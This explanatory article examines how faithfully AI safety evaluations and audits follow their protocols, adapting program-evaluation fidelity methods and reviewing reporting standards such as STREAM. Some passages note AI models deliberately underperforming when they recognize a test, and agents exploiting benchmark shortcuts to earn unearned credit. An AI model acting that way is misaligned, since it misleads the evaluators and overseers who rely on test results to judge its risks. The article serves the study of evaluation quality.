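# How closely AI safety evaluations and audits follow their published protocols

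## Evaluation protocols and what following them means

AI safety evaluations test whether an advanced AI model can cause, or tends to cause, serious harm. Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to release with it. An evaluation protocol is a plan, written before a test, that covers what the testers will test for, which model they will test, how and for how long they will test it, and how they will score and use the results. Fidelity is how closely the testers then follow the protocol. The term comes from program evaluation, the field that studies whether social and health programs work.

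Anthropic wrote in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that a safety claim "is only as sound as the eval behind it". Outsiders rarely see the test itself, only its conclusion, for example that a model cannot meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, so it matters whether the evaluators followed their protocol.

### Who tests, and how

Developers test their own models first. Their internal teams usually check whether a model has crossed some threshold of dangerous ability and, if it has, whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Government institutes also test models, sometimes before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have found safety problems in unreleased models that the developers then fixed. Some independent evaluators, such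 as METR and Apollo Research, have tested OpenAI's models with access to the models' reasoning. Others publish results on every major release, such as Gray Swan, whose *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 78 model reports in November 2026. But most outside evaluators had no more access at the end of 2025 than an ordinary user, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

The simplest kind of test is the question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with answers graded by a program, often another language model. It is cheap and easy to repeat. Agent tasks are harder to set up. In these, the model works through many steps towards a goal, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a server. To do this it needs a scaffold, also called a harness, which is software that gives it tools and memory and lets it take repeated steps. Engineers at Anthropic point out that testing an agent means testing the scaffold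 and the model together.

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system behave harmfully, for instance by searching for a prompt that gets past its safeguards. Gray Swan runs public red-teaming contests and reuses the attacks in its own tests. An uplift study is a trial that measures how much better people perform a task with access to an AI system than with something like an internet search. Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, and Anthropic reserves the term "safety eval" for them.

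An audit is broader than any of these. It is an independent check of a system, or of a company's practices or claims, against a stated standard. Auditors may read internal records and interview staff as well as test models.

### What a negative result depends on

When an evaluator concludes that a model could not break into a simulated company network, that conclusion applies to the version tested, with the tools and time it was given.

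The model cannot attempt the attack without a command line, and even with one, it may use up a small budget before it finishes. When AISI raised the budget on its own simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget tested. OpenAI, which cites this result in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), recommends that evaluators report such a score as a lower bound. It adds that if the setup stops a model from doing something it could otherwise do, "the score does not measure the capability being claimed".

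Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools, retries or extra training. One obstacle is that a model with its safeguards switched on may refuse a task it could have done, and a refusal looks the same as a failure in a summary score.

The evaluator may also have tested a different version of the model from the one the company released. Developers save a model repeatedly during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. If the evaluator tested an early checkpoint and later training made the model better at writing exploits, the negative result applies to a model that nobody will use. Even the same checkpoint can become more dangerous when the company gives it a new tool or loosens a filter. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift".

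Scoring can also make a result too high. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a person would need for it. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then read the runs and found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tasks. The estimate fell to about 6 hours without those successes, and a reader who sees only the number cannot tell whether they were counted.

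### Published protocols and their legal force

The best-known protocols are the companies' own safety frameworks, which are published policies on what dangers a company tests for, when it tests for them, and how it will respond to the results. METR compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine specified when or how often the company would run evaluations. Only seven committed the company to drawing out a model's full ability. Under the other five, a company could do this badly, and so run a poor test, without breaking any promise about it.

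Frameworks began as voluntary commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish them. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The company still writes most of the content, so it runs a greater risk of breaching a precise framework than a vague one.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties apply whether or not a provider signs. The lead drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under this part of the law.

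The Chapter is far more specific than most company frameworks. Signatories commit to eliciting model capabilities at least as well as the relevant malicious users could, and to giving evaluation teams enough time. The Chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is enough for most risks and methods. Signatories also commit to bringing in independent external evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or an early search finds nobody qualified. A company that searched properly, found no one and released its model anyway would have followed the Code, provided it accounted for the added uncertainty when judging the risk.

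Signatories must also assess, at least every 12 months, whether they have adhered to their framework, and record any instances of non-adherence and the reasons. However, much of the wording is open to interpretation, such as "adequate" access and "appropriate" time, and the 20 days are an example rather than a minimum.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, has published a non-binding report on third-party assessments. The report describes what members do or are considering, and states that it is not a standard. It groups outside assessments by whether they are meant to confirm the developer's own work, test the same claims by different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks.

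The other is *Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public AI institutes from nine countries and the EU. It is written for third-party evaluators and gives the most practical detail. For example, evaluators should keep the questions they use to tune prompts separate from those used for the final score, so that they don't fit the setup to the scored questions. They should also record the model version, the provider and every relevant setting, and keep full logs.

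The Network's definition of a protocol is looser than the one above. It covers all the procedures carried out during an evaluation, which would include steps improvised halfway through. The Network also counts preregistration as best practice. Evaluators document, review and approve the experiments before they start work on the model, so a later reader can compare what they did with what they planned.

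The guidance covers only automatically graded tests, mostly of capability. It excludes red-teaming, agent tasks, uplift studies and propensity tests, which make up much of the testing that matters most for severe risks. Many of its practices still carry over to agents. The institutes plan to focus particularly on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

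The most developed scheme for audits is a proposal by Brundage and colleagues, which defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In their account, no law requires either level. The costs below are their rough estimates, which they call highly uncertain.

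| Level | Duration and access | Estimated cost | Departures from stated practice that auditors could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; ordinary query access to several model versions, some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Glaring gaps between policies and documents, but not gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; deeper system access, samples of logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Gaps between policy and practice in the areas they sample |
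| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; full access to models, records and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Most corner-cutting and concealment |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs |

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is the important one for fidelity. At AAL-1, auditors rely largely on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they re-run a sample of its internal evaluations to verify that staff conducted them as described, and they check that the audited model is the one deployed. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of only a few assessments that reached even AAL-1. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, given investment in shared methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They considered AAL-4 infeasible at the time.

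### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

A safety test can go wrong in several places, and critics often fail to distinguish them. In a hypothetical biology test, the protocol requires the final version of a model to look for errors planted in 100 published laboratory procedures, with ten attempts at each and safeguards off.

Fidelity measures the gap between an evaluation's protocol and what the testers do. For example, testers who run short of time might make three attempts instead of ten and use an earlier checkpoint.

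Now suppose the company's published report gives the score but omits the number of attempts and the checkpoint, leaving a gap between what the testers did and what the company reported. This can happen even when the testers followed the protocol exactly, and a candid report can prevent it even when they did not. Brundage and colleagues complain that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether someone softened or withheld bad news. Some omissions have a good reason. The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for openness in *What information should AI evaluators share?* but accepts that evaluators should withhold details that would help an attacker.

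Finally, even testers who follow the protocol exactly and report everything may learn little about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Batalis (2026) points out in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that spotting planted errors in a written procedure is not direct evidence that a model can help someone whose experiment has just failed. She compares this to the difference between naming the capital of Laos from memory and picking it from a list with London, Paris and Rome. Evaluators call this a problem of validity, which concerns whether a test measures what it claims to and whether the result carries over to the outside world.

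It is useful to keep the gaps apart because each needs a different check. The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways for outsiders to confirm a developer's work. In a methodology review, experts examine whether the test design measures the right thing. In a holistic review, they trace the reasoning from the evidence to the safety conclusion. The Forum acknowledges that neither review can establish whether the testers followed the design, since documents show how a company intended things to work. Replication, in which outsiders run the test again, comes closest to establishing this, and it sometimes exposes mistakes in how the developer ran the original. But it requires a nearly identical model and a complete record of the procedure, which the Forum says are often hard to get. Models also give different answers from one run to the next, so a different result does not prove that anyone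 broke the protocol.

OpenAI drew a similar distinction in September 2026, when it published its priorities for outside assessors. They are to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is managing a given risk adequately. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants to know whether the evidence holds up and, separately, whether the team followed the conditions of the safety case.

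Some departures from a protocol improve the evaluation. If a task cannot be solved because a file is missing, for example, an evaluator might restore the file and rerun the task. A simple count of deviations would treat this repair the same as switching to the wrong model checkpoint. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science expects evaluators to adjust prompts and settings as they learn how a model behaves, and to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

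## Measuring fidelity: methods from program evaluation

Program evaluators measure fidelity so that they know what they have evaluated. A school might adopt a twelve-session drug-prevention course but teach only eight of the sessions and skip the role-play. If its pupils go on to use drugs at the usual rate, the course may be ineffective, or it may have failed because it wasn't taught in full. For a long time few researchers checked. *Program integrity in primary and early secondary prevention* (Dane and Schneider, 1998) reviewed 162 studies of prevention programs from 1980 to 1994 and found that only 39 had a set procedure for documenting fidelity. Only 13 of those accounted for differences in fidelity when analysing the program's effects.

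### From five dimensions to one measure

Dane and Schneider also listed the five dimensions of fidelity that the field usually uses. Adherence is how closely staff stick to the program as designed. Exposure, or dose, is how much of the program participants receive. Quality of delivery is how well staff deliver it, and participant responsiveness is how far participants engage with it. Program differentiation is what sets the program apart from others.

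Researchers then disagreed about whether measuring any one dimension on the list was enough or whether a complete picture required all five. Carroll, Patterson and colleagues (2007) argued in *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* that both camps had overlooked how the dimensions affect one another. In their framework, measuring fidelity means measuring adherence, which has four parts: content, coverage, frequency and duration. Content is the program's active ingredients, such as the skills a parenting course teaches. Coverage is whether everyone who should take part does so. Frequency and duration are how often and for how long they take part.

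Carroll and colleagues treated quality of delivery and participant responsiveness as moderators, meaning factors that raise or lower adherence. They added two more moderators, program complexity and facilitation, which includes manuals, training and feedback. The evidence for complexity includes a study of family doctors, who were almost twice as likely to follow clear, detailed recommendations as vague ones. They had less evidence for facilitation because no study had yet measured its moderating effect.

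They removed program differentiation from the measurement and replaced it with a separate task, identifying the essential components. These are the parts the program needs to have its intended effect. Researchers can ask the designers which parts these are or, better, compare results across studies that delivered different parts. If nobody knows which components are essential, staff have to deliver all of them.

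Most of this carries over to AI testing:

| Element | In a health or social program | In an AI safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Lessons, skills or treatments | Tasks, tools, prompts and safeguard settings |
| Coverage | Share of the intended people who take part | Share of the planned model versions, risk areas and languages that testers cover |
| Frequency | Number of sessions | Number of attempts at each task |
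| Duration | Length of each session and of the program | Time or token budget for each attempt, and length of the testing period |
| Complexity | Number of parts and clarity of the instructions | The same: a fixed question set is simpler to run than a long agent task |
| Facilitation | Manuals, training, feedback | Documentation, trial runs, engineering help from the developer |
| Quality of delivery | Teaching or clinical skill | Skill at elicitation |
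| Participant responsiveness | Interest and engagement | How the model reacts to being tested |
| Essential components | Parts without which the program does not work | Parts without which the conclusion does not follow |

*Systematic evaluation of implementation fidelity of complex interventions* (Hasson, 2010) added context and recruitment to the moderators, the factors that can affect how closely a protocol is followed. For an AI test, context would include a release deadline or the terms of the evaluator's contract, and recruitment would include how a company chose its red-teamers.

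Participant responsiveness changes the most when applied to AI evaluations. A teacher can usually see that a class is bored, but a model that recognizes a test and deliberately underperforms may give answers that look like ordinary failures. Testers can therefore carry out every step of the protocol and still get the wrong result. Carroll and colleagues also count the people who deliver a program among its participants, because teachers who liked a program followed it more closely. In AI evaluations, these people would be the evaluators and the developer's engineers, some of whom may not welcome a test that could delay a release.

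### Type III errors

In statistics, a Type I error is a false alarm and a Type II error is a missed effect. Program evaluators add a Type III error, which is judging a program by its results when staff never properly delivered it. Hasson describes a classic case from Dobson and Cook, who studied a program for ex-offenders. Only one client in twenty had received the program described in the methods section, so evaluators could learn almost nothing about that program from the results.

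If a job program raised employment by 40 percentage points among the people who received it, but only 5% of clients received it, the gain across all clients would be 2 percentage points. An evaluator who looked only at the results would probably conclude that the program did not work. Likewise, if a model could break into a simulated network in 40% of attempts when its command line worked, but the command line crashed at the start of 95% of attempts, the model would succeed in 2% of attempts overall.

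A Type III error may lead a government to drop a useful social program, but in a test for dangerous abilities it may lead a company to release a dangerous model.

Staff can also get a good result for the wrong reason, by delivering something quite unlike the planned program. Similarly, shortcuts inflated METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4.

### Whether fidelity affects results

*Implementation Matters* (Durlak and DuPre, 2008) reviews evidence on 542 programs for children and adolescents. For 59 of these, researchers had directly compared the level of delivery with outcomes. In 45 of the 59, better delivery was associated with better results on at least half of the outcomes. In 8 of the other 14, delivery varied so little between groups that the researchers may have had little chance of finding a link.

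In one meta-analysis of mentoring programs, those that monitored delivery had an average effect of 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.06 for those that reported no monitoring. Monitoring may not explain all of this difference, since organizations that monitor their staff may also be better run in other ways.

Programs often got positive results with delivery levels of around 60%. Few studies exceeded 80%, and none recorded 100% for every provider. Providers in the same study often differed by 20 to 40 percentage points. An average hides these differences, so an AI evaluator with several testers or task sets should report adherence for each one.

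Adopting 60% as a pass mark for AI tests would be a mistake, because testers who follow 60% of a protocol may still have tested the wrong model. Partial completion is less of a problem in a parenting course, where parents who attend 60% of the sessions may still learn something useful.

Results from later studies are more mixed. Martin, Steele and colleagues (2023), in *The Association Between Facilitator Competent Adherence and Outcomes in Parenting Programs*, reviewed 18 studies in which observers rated how closely and how skilfully staff delivered a parenting program. Six studies linked better delivery to better results on every outcome, eight found this link for some outcomes, and four found no link. None linked better delivery to worse results overall, although one found signs that a medium level of adherence might work best for one outcome. No study assigned staff to deliver the program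 well or badly, so other differences between staff members could explain the links.

*The Role of Program Implementation Quality in Family-Focused Substance-Use Prevention* (Hur, Chilenski and colleagues, 2026) found no link between adherence and later substance use among 673 young people, possibly because adherence was high in every group, averaging 91% and never falling below 84%. Participant responsiveness did matter for the young people at highest risk, who had lower substance use on five of seven measures when their groups were more engaged. If the same holds for AI tests, evaluators who record only whether testers completed each step could miss what matters most, the model's reaction.

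None of this transfers directly to tests, which are meant to find something out rather than change people as programs do. A test succeeds if its conclusion is correct, and researchers can check that only if they know the right answer some other way. The closest equivalent is an experiment that changes one test condition at a time, as AISI did when it raised the token budget.

### Self-reports and observers

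Researchers usually measure adherence by asking the staff or by sending observers, and the two methods can give very different results. *Post-traumatic stress disorder interventions for children and adolescents affected by war*, a review of programs in the Middle East, describes a study in which school counsellors reported 94% adherence and observers found 60%. In two of the studies that Durlak and DuPre reviewed, observers' ratings predicted at least some of the outcomes, while the providers' own ratings predicted none.

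Staff can rate their own work consistently but inaccurately. *Therapist self-report reliability and accuracy* (Marino, Porter and colleagues, 2026) compared therapists' ratings of 165 family therapy sessions with those of trained observers. The ratings agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. Therapists could broadly tell the sessions in which they had used a lot of family therapy techniques from those in which they had used few. But they overstated their use of these techniques in sessions with a single client. They were more accurate when several family members were in the room, which the researchers had not expected.

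Feedback does not reliably make self-ratings more accurate. *Correspondence between practitioners' self-assessment and independent motivational interviewing treatment integrity ratings* (Beckman, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2022) followed 134 staff at Swedish institutions for a year. Their ratings of their own motivational interviewing were only weakly related to independent ratings. Those who received monthly feedback based on the independent ratings judged themselves no more accurately than those in ordinary group supervision. However, supervisors and staff never compared the two sets of ratings together, and 40% of participants dropped out.

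An AI company's statement that it followed its own protocol is a self-report. Unlike therapists, AI evaluators can have a computer log every step of every run, so an outside rater can check all the runs instead of a few recorded sessions. This only works if the evaluators keep and hand over all the logs, including those from runs they discarded.

Raters should also not know the test's result, since seeing a reassuring one may make them more forgiving about missing steps. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026), a study of automated research, used a language model to judge, without seeing the results, whether other AI systems had implemented a research idea as specified. In one set of checks, the researchers planted 288 obvious violations (144 implementations paired with the wrong specification and 144 empty ones), and the model caught them all. The model also judged each implementation twice,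 with different prompts, but the researchers note that agreement between the two judgments shows only that the model is consistent.

### Scoring adherence

Fidelity is usually scored as the share of prescribed components that staff delivered. In *Development and Preliminary Findings of a Modified WHO Caregiver Skills Training Program*, a study of a course for parents of autistic children in China, the researchers divided the number of completed components by the number that applied to each session. Under the same rule, an AI test would leave out a step for handling refusals if the model never refused. The rater needs to decide which steps apply, because testers could raise their own score by declaring the steps they missed irrelevant.

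In an invented example, a company wants to show that a model it is about to release cannot break into a certain type of computer network. The company's protocol has eight components, and a rater scores each one 1 if the testers delivered it in full, 0.5 if they delivered part of it and 0 if they delivered none of it.

| Component | Protocol | What the testers did | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The checkpoint due for release | Used an earlier checkpoint | 0 |
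| Safeguards | Off | As planned | 1 |
| Scaffold | Command line and a listed set of tools | As planned | 1 |
| Budget | 100 million tokens per attempt | As planned | 1 |
| Attempts | 300, each on a newly generated network | Made 150 | 0.5 |
| Prompt tuning | On separate practice networks | As planned | 1 |
| Log review | Two people read every log | One person read every log | 0.5 |
| Success criteria | Fixed before the test | As planned | 1 |

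The total is 5 + (2 × 0.5) + 0 = 6 out of 8, or 75%, which is good by the standards of the programs that Durlak and DuPre reviewed. The company concludes that its model is safe to release because the tested model failed every attempt. This does not follow, because the testers never tested the model that the company is releasing.

If the testers had used the right checkpoint but tuned their prompts on the same networks they used for scoring, the fidelity score would again be 75%, but the conclusion would be much better supported. Tuning on the scored networks tends to make a model look more capable than it is, so if the model still failed every time, the evidence that it cannot do the task is no weaker. If the company had instead wanted to advertise the model's skill at finding security flaws, separate practice networks would have been essential. Which components are essential therefore depends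 on the claim, and the protocol should specify them before the test.

Weighting the components helps only a little. If the model version counted five times as much as any other component, the score would fall to 6/12, or 50%, but a reader still could not tell from that score that the claim was unsupported. It is better to report the essential components separately and treat the claim as unsupported if any of them is missing.

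The score should also cover actions that testers must not take. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents that review patients' health records, has a checklist of this kind. A clinical board listed the actions that a sound review requires, which have positive weights, and those it prohibits, which have negative weights. The benchmark scores these actions separately from the agent's answer, because an agent can reach the right answer by an improper shortcut. An AI evaluation protocol could similarly prohibit changing the success criteria after seeing the results.

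### How many attempts are enough

The half mark for attempts in the example is a simple fraction, which is a poor guide to how much the missing attempts weaken the evidence. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p*, the chance that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with no successes. This is an upper bound at 95% confidence, and it is close to 3/*n*.

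| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of seeing no success if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 5% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 30% |

If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts, testers who make only 60 attempts will see no successes in nearly a third of tests. Whether this matters depends on the claim. Sixty failures are ample evidence that the success rate is below 10%, but far too few to show that it is below 1%. The full 300 attempts are an essential component for that claim.

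Even a bound of 1% may not be very reassuring. An attacker who can retry 100 times, with a 1% chance each time, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to AI red-teaming and calculates that testers need 299 clean trials to rule out a harm rate of 1% at this level of confidence. For rarer harms, the number of trials needed soon becomes impractical. Kaur compares harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a well-known benchmark, is 77% as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of about 44%.

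The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is often untrue. The testers might, for example, make ten attempts on each of 30 networks instead of generating a new network every time. If the network alone determined whether the model got in, the 300 attempts would carry no more information than 30, and the bound would rise to 9.5%. If the model recognized the test and held back, it would fail every attempt for the same reason, and more attempts would not make the estimate more reliable.

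Testers' skill can make up for a small dose of testing. In an illustrative calculation, Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign of this kind would be as much evidence of safety as a clean result on about 4,400 ordinary benchmark prompts, for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. A campaign that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence, however high its success rate. A protocol that specifies only the number of attempts therefore leaves out how well the testers can tell dangerous models from acceptable ones.

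### Agreement between raters

Two people may disagree about whether testers delivered a component. In the Chinese caregiver study, two raters agreed 85% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because raters who mark nearly everything as delivered will often agree by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In these two invented cases, raters A and B each judge 100 components:

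| | Most components delivered | About half delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Both say delivered | 80 | 45 |
| Both say not delivered | 5 | 40 |
| Only A says delivered | 10 | 10 |
| Only B says delivered | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 78% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.32 | 0.70 |

In the left-hand column, A says "delivered" 90% of the time and B 85% of the time. By chance, they would both say "delivered" in 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of cases and both say "not delivered" in 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%, so the expected chance agreement is 78%. With observed agreement of 0.85, kappa is (0.85 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78), or 0.32.

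Marino and colleagues used the intraclass correlation rather than kappa. They counted values below 0.40 as poor agreement, 0.60 to 0.74 as good, and 0.75 or more as excellent. On that scale, the same 85% agreement is poor in one case and good in the other.

AI evaluations will probably resemble the left-hand column, since testers carry out most steps of most protocols. The raters in that column agreed on many components that nobody doubted, but they agreed on only 5 of the 20 components that at least one of them thought were missing. Kappa can also seem too low when nearly everything falls into one category, so it is best to publish the full table.

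Agreement can be much better on some items than on others. In Marino and colleagues' study, therapists and observers agreed well on whether a session had covered parental monitoring and rules (0.72), but poorly on whether it had explored the family's core relational themes (0.31). Two raters of an AI test should easily agree on which checkpoint the testers used, at least if the logs record it. They may well disagree about whether the testers made a serious effort to elicit the model's abilities, unless the protocol defines a serious effort.

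### Strict fidelity or adaptation

Program evaluators have argued for decades about whether staff should be free to change a program. Those who favour strict fidelity worry that changes will remove whatever made it work. Carroll and colleagues cite the view that advocates of local adaptation have exaggerated their case, at least where the evidence does not support adaptation. Those who favour adaptation reply that successful programs fit local needs, and that a program designed for one group may confuse or bore another.

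Limited evidence favours some adaptation. Only three of the studies Durlak and DuPre reviewed measured adaptation, and all three found that it was associated with better outcomes. Berkel, Mauricio and colleagues (2011), in *Putting the Pieces Together*, think the dispute comes partly from treating every change as a failure of fidelity. They cite Blakely and colleagues (1987), who separated additions from modifications. One addition was to question children individually at the end of a session to reinforce what they had learned. One modification was to let crime victims send a written statement about a young offender's hearing when the program required them to attend. Additions were associated with better results, beyond the effect of fidelity, and modifications made no significant difference. Staff who made additions also tended to follow the original program closely.

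In a research brief, ASPE, a policy office in the US health department, takes the middle position that staff may change anything except the essential components. Carroll and colleagues take the same view. This requires knowing which components are essential, but Berkel and colleagues report that researchers have rarely tested that. Dane and Schneider saw no conflict between adapting a program and checking its fidelity. This seems right, since evaluators cannot learn whether a change helped unless someone recorded it.

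For AI tests, the middle position works best when the protocol lists the essential components and who may change the rest. The distinction between additions and modifications is useful here too. Testers who complete the planned attempts and then try a better scaffold can report both results, but if they switch halfway through, they may not have enough attempts with either scaffold.

Additions can still bias a result when testers make them selectively. Testers who recheck only the model's successes and discard any invalid ones, such as those achieved through a shortcut, will tend to make the model look less capable than it is. They should check the failures just as carefully, because a broken tool can cause a failure.

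Red-teaming needs more freedom than a benchmark. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that some red-teaming is meant to produce an example of bad behavior or find a problem nobody had thought of, not to measure anything. If a red-teamer gets a model to give working instructions for a weapon, it hardly matters whether they followed a script. But if they find nothing and the company cites this as evidence of safety, readers need to know how long they spent, what they tried and what access they had. A red-teaming protocol can set the time and access and leave the choice of attacks open.

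### Whether anyone has scored an AI audit this way

Searches of the preprint server arXiv for papers from 2025 onwards found no study that scored an audit of a frontier AI system with a fidelity instrument. Such a study may exist elsewhere, but readers cannot look up an established fidelity score for, say, a company's last ten evaluations.

Researchers have scored things close to fidelity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' published policies against weighted criteria. One company scored 25% on external replication of its evaluations because it had committed to external red-teaming but not to independent benchmarks or uplift studies. These grades measure what a company has promised, so it could score well without running the tests.

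*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) applies a rubric to eight influential papers, two of them on red-teaming and safety evaluation. Its authors scored the papers themselves, and eight papers are too few to show what is typical of the field. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a checklist for documenting an audit. Its items include which protocol the auditors followed, how many auditors there were and how much time they spent. A completed card would give a fidelity rater much of the information they need, but the checklist does not measure whether the auditors followed the protocol.

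*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest study in method. The researchers examined the records of 2,385 runs from 15 agent benchmarks to see whether the agents had earned their scores through the ability each benchmark was meant to test. A language model searched the records for evidence that the setup had exposed a shortcut, that the agent had used it, and that the agent had received credit for the result. Automatic checks then confirmed that the evidence the model cited was in the records. The researchers found that agents exploited exposed shortcuts in 67% of the runs on one science benchmark.

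That study examines validity rather than fidelity, but a fidelity study could use much the same method. Raters would compare each run with a dated protocol and look for a wrong checkpoint, a missing tool or an early stop. They would need both the protocol and the logs, and companies seldom publish either in full.

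## What published evaluation reports show and leave out

AI companies usually publish their safety test results in a system card, a report that comes out with the model. Several research groups have used checklists to record which details these reports include. The checklists measure how completely a company reports its tests, not how well it runs them. A company may describe a careful test in two lines or publish a long account that is wrong. xAI used its model card for Grok 4.1 to correct an error in its earlier reporting, as Abraham and Bucknall note in *Silent Updates* (2026). Missing details still matter because outsiders cannot check whether a test followed a part of the protocol that nobody has described.

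### The STREAM standard

STREAM, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", is a checklist for reports on tests of dangerous abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They modeled it partly on medicine's CONSORT guidelines, which list what a clinical trial report should contain. The first version covers only question benchmarks on chemical and biological misuse, partly because experts agree more about which abilities would be dangerous in this area than in most others.

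The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | What a report should give |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat that the test bears on, the results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and a sample question with a response |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, how graders marked the answers, and how far they agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the techniques for drawing out the model's ability |
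| Performance | Average or maximum scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Human scores on the same test and who the people were, or a reason for having none |
| Interpretation | The conclusion and the evidence for it, what would have overturned it, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

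Each criterion has a minimum for partial credit and a longer list of elements for full credit. If publishing a detail would help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

Someone rating how closely an evaluation followed its protocol could use much of the STREAM checklist, especially the items on elicitation. STREAM also covers whether the developer registered in advance which results would overturn its conclusion. But it has no separate item for departures from the developer's own test plan, so a company could score well without mentioning that it had planned 300 attempts and made 150.

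### Three reports from 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the scores reflect what they chose to report, and leaving something out broke no rule. The reports were among the most detailed of the time. Some other companies had published nothing on their flagship models, or too little to compare.

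For most tests, two analysts independently judged every criterion that applied and wrote down their reasons. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a single analyst made the first assessment. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements and voted on the few that remained. Before finalizing the scores, the researchers sent them to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

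| Report | Criteria met at least in part | A detail it gave | A detail it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 on one laboratory-protocol test, 8 of 22 on long-form biology questions | How OpenAI had changed the laboratory-protocol test from multiple choice to open answers | How the easier format of a virology test might affect its result |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test | Thresholds for individual benchmarks | A sample question from a private 33-question test on bioweapons |
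| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test | Confidence intervals for its virology score | Human expert scores |

The companies often left out different information when reporting on the same test. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), in which a model troubleshoots laboratory experiments. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its score but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

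Comparing a model's scores with those of human experts can change how its results are interpreted. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and found that it had improved somewhat on six tests. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. However, the comparison on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) favors the model because the experts had taken a harder version.

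The format of a test matters too. OpenAI gave o3 the VCT as ordinary multiple choice with one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires picking out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology than the old one. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it. But OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier format might hide an improvement.

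Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met, in full or in part, by at least one of the three reports, so the companies could close many gaps by copying each other. No report met the other seven. The most notable of these required a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have led the company to a different conclusion.

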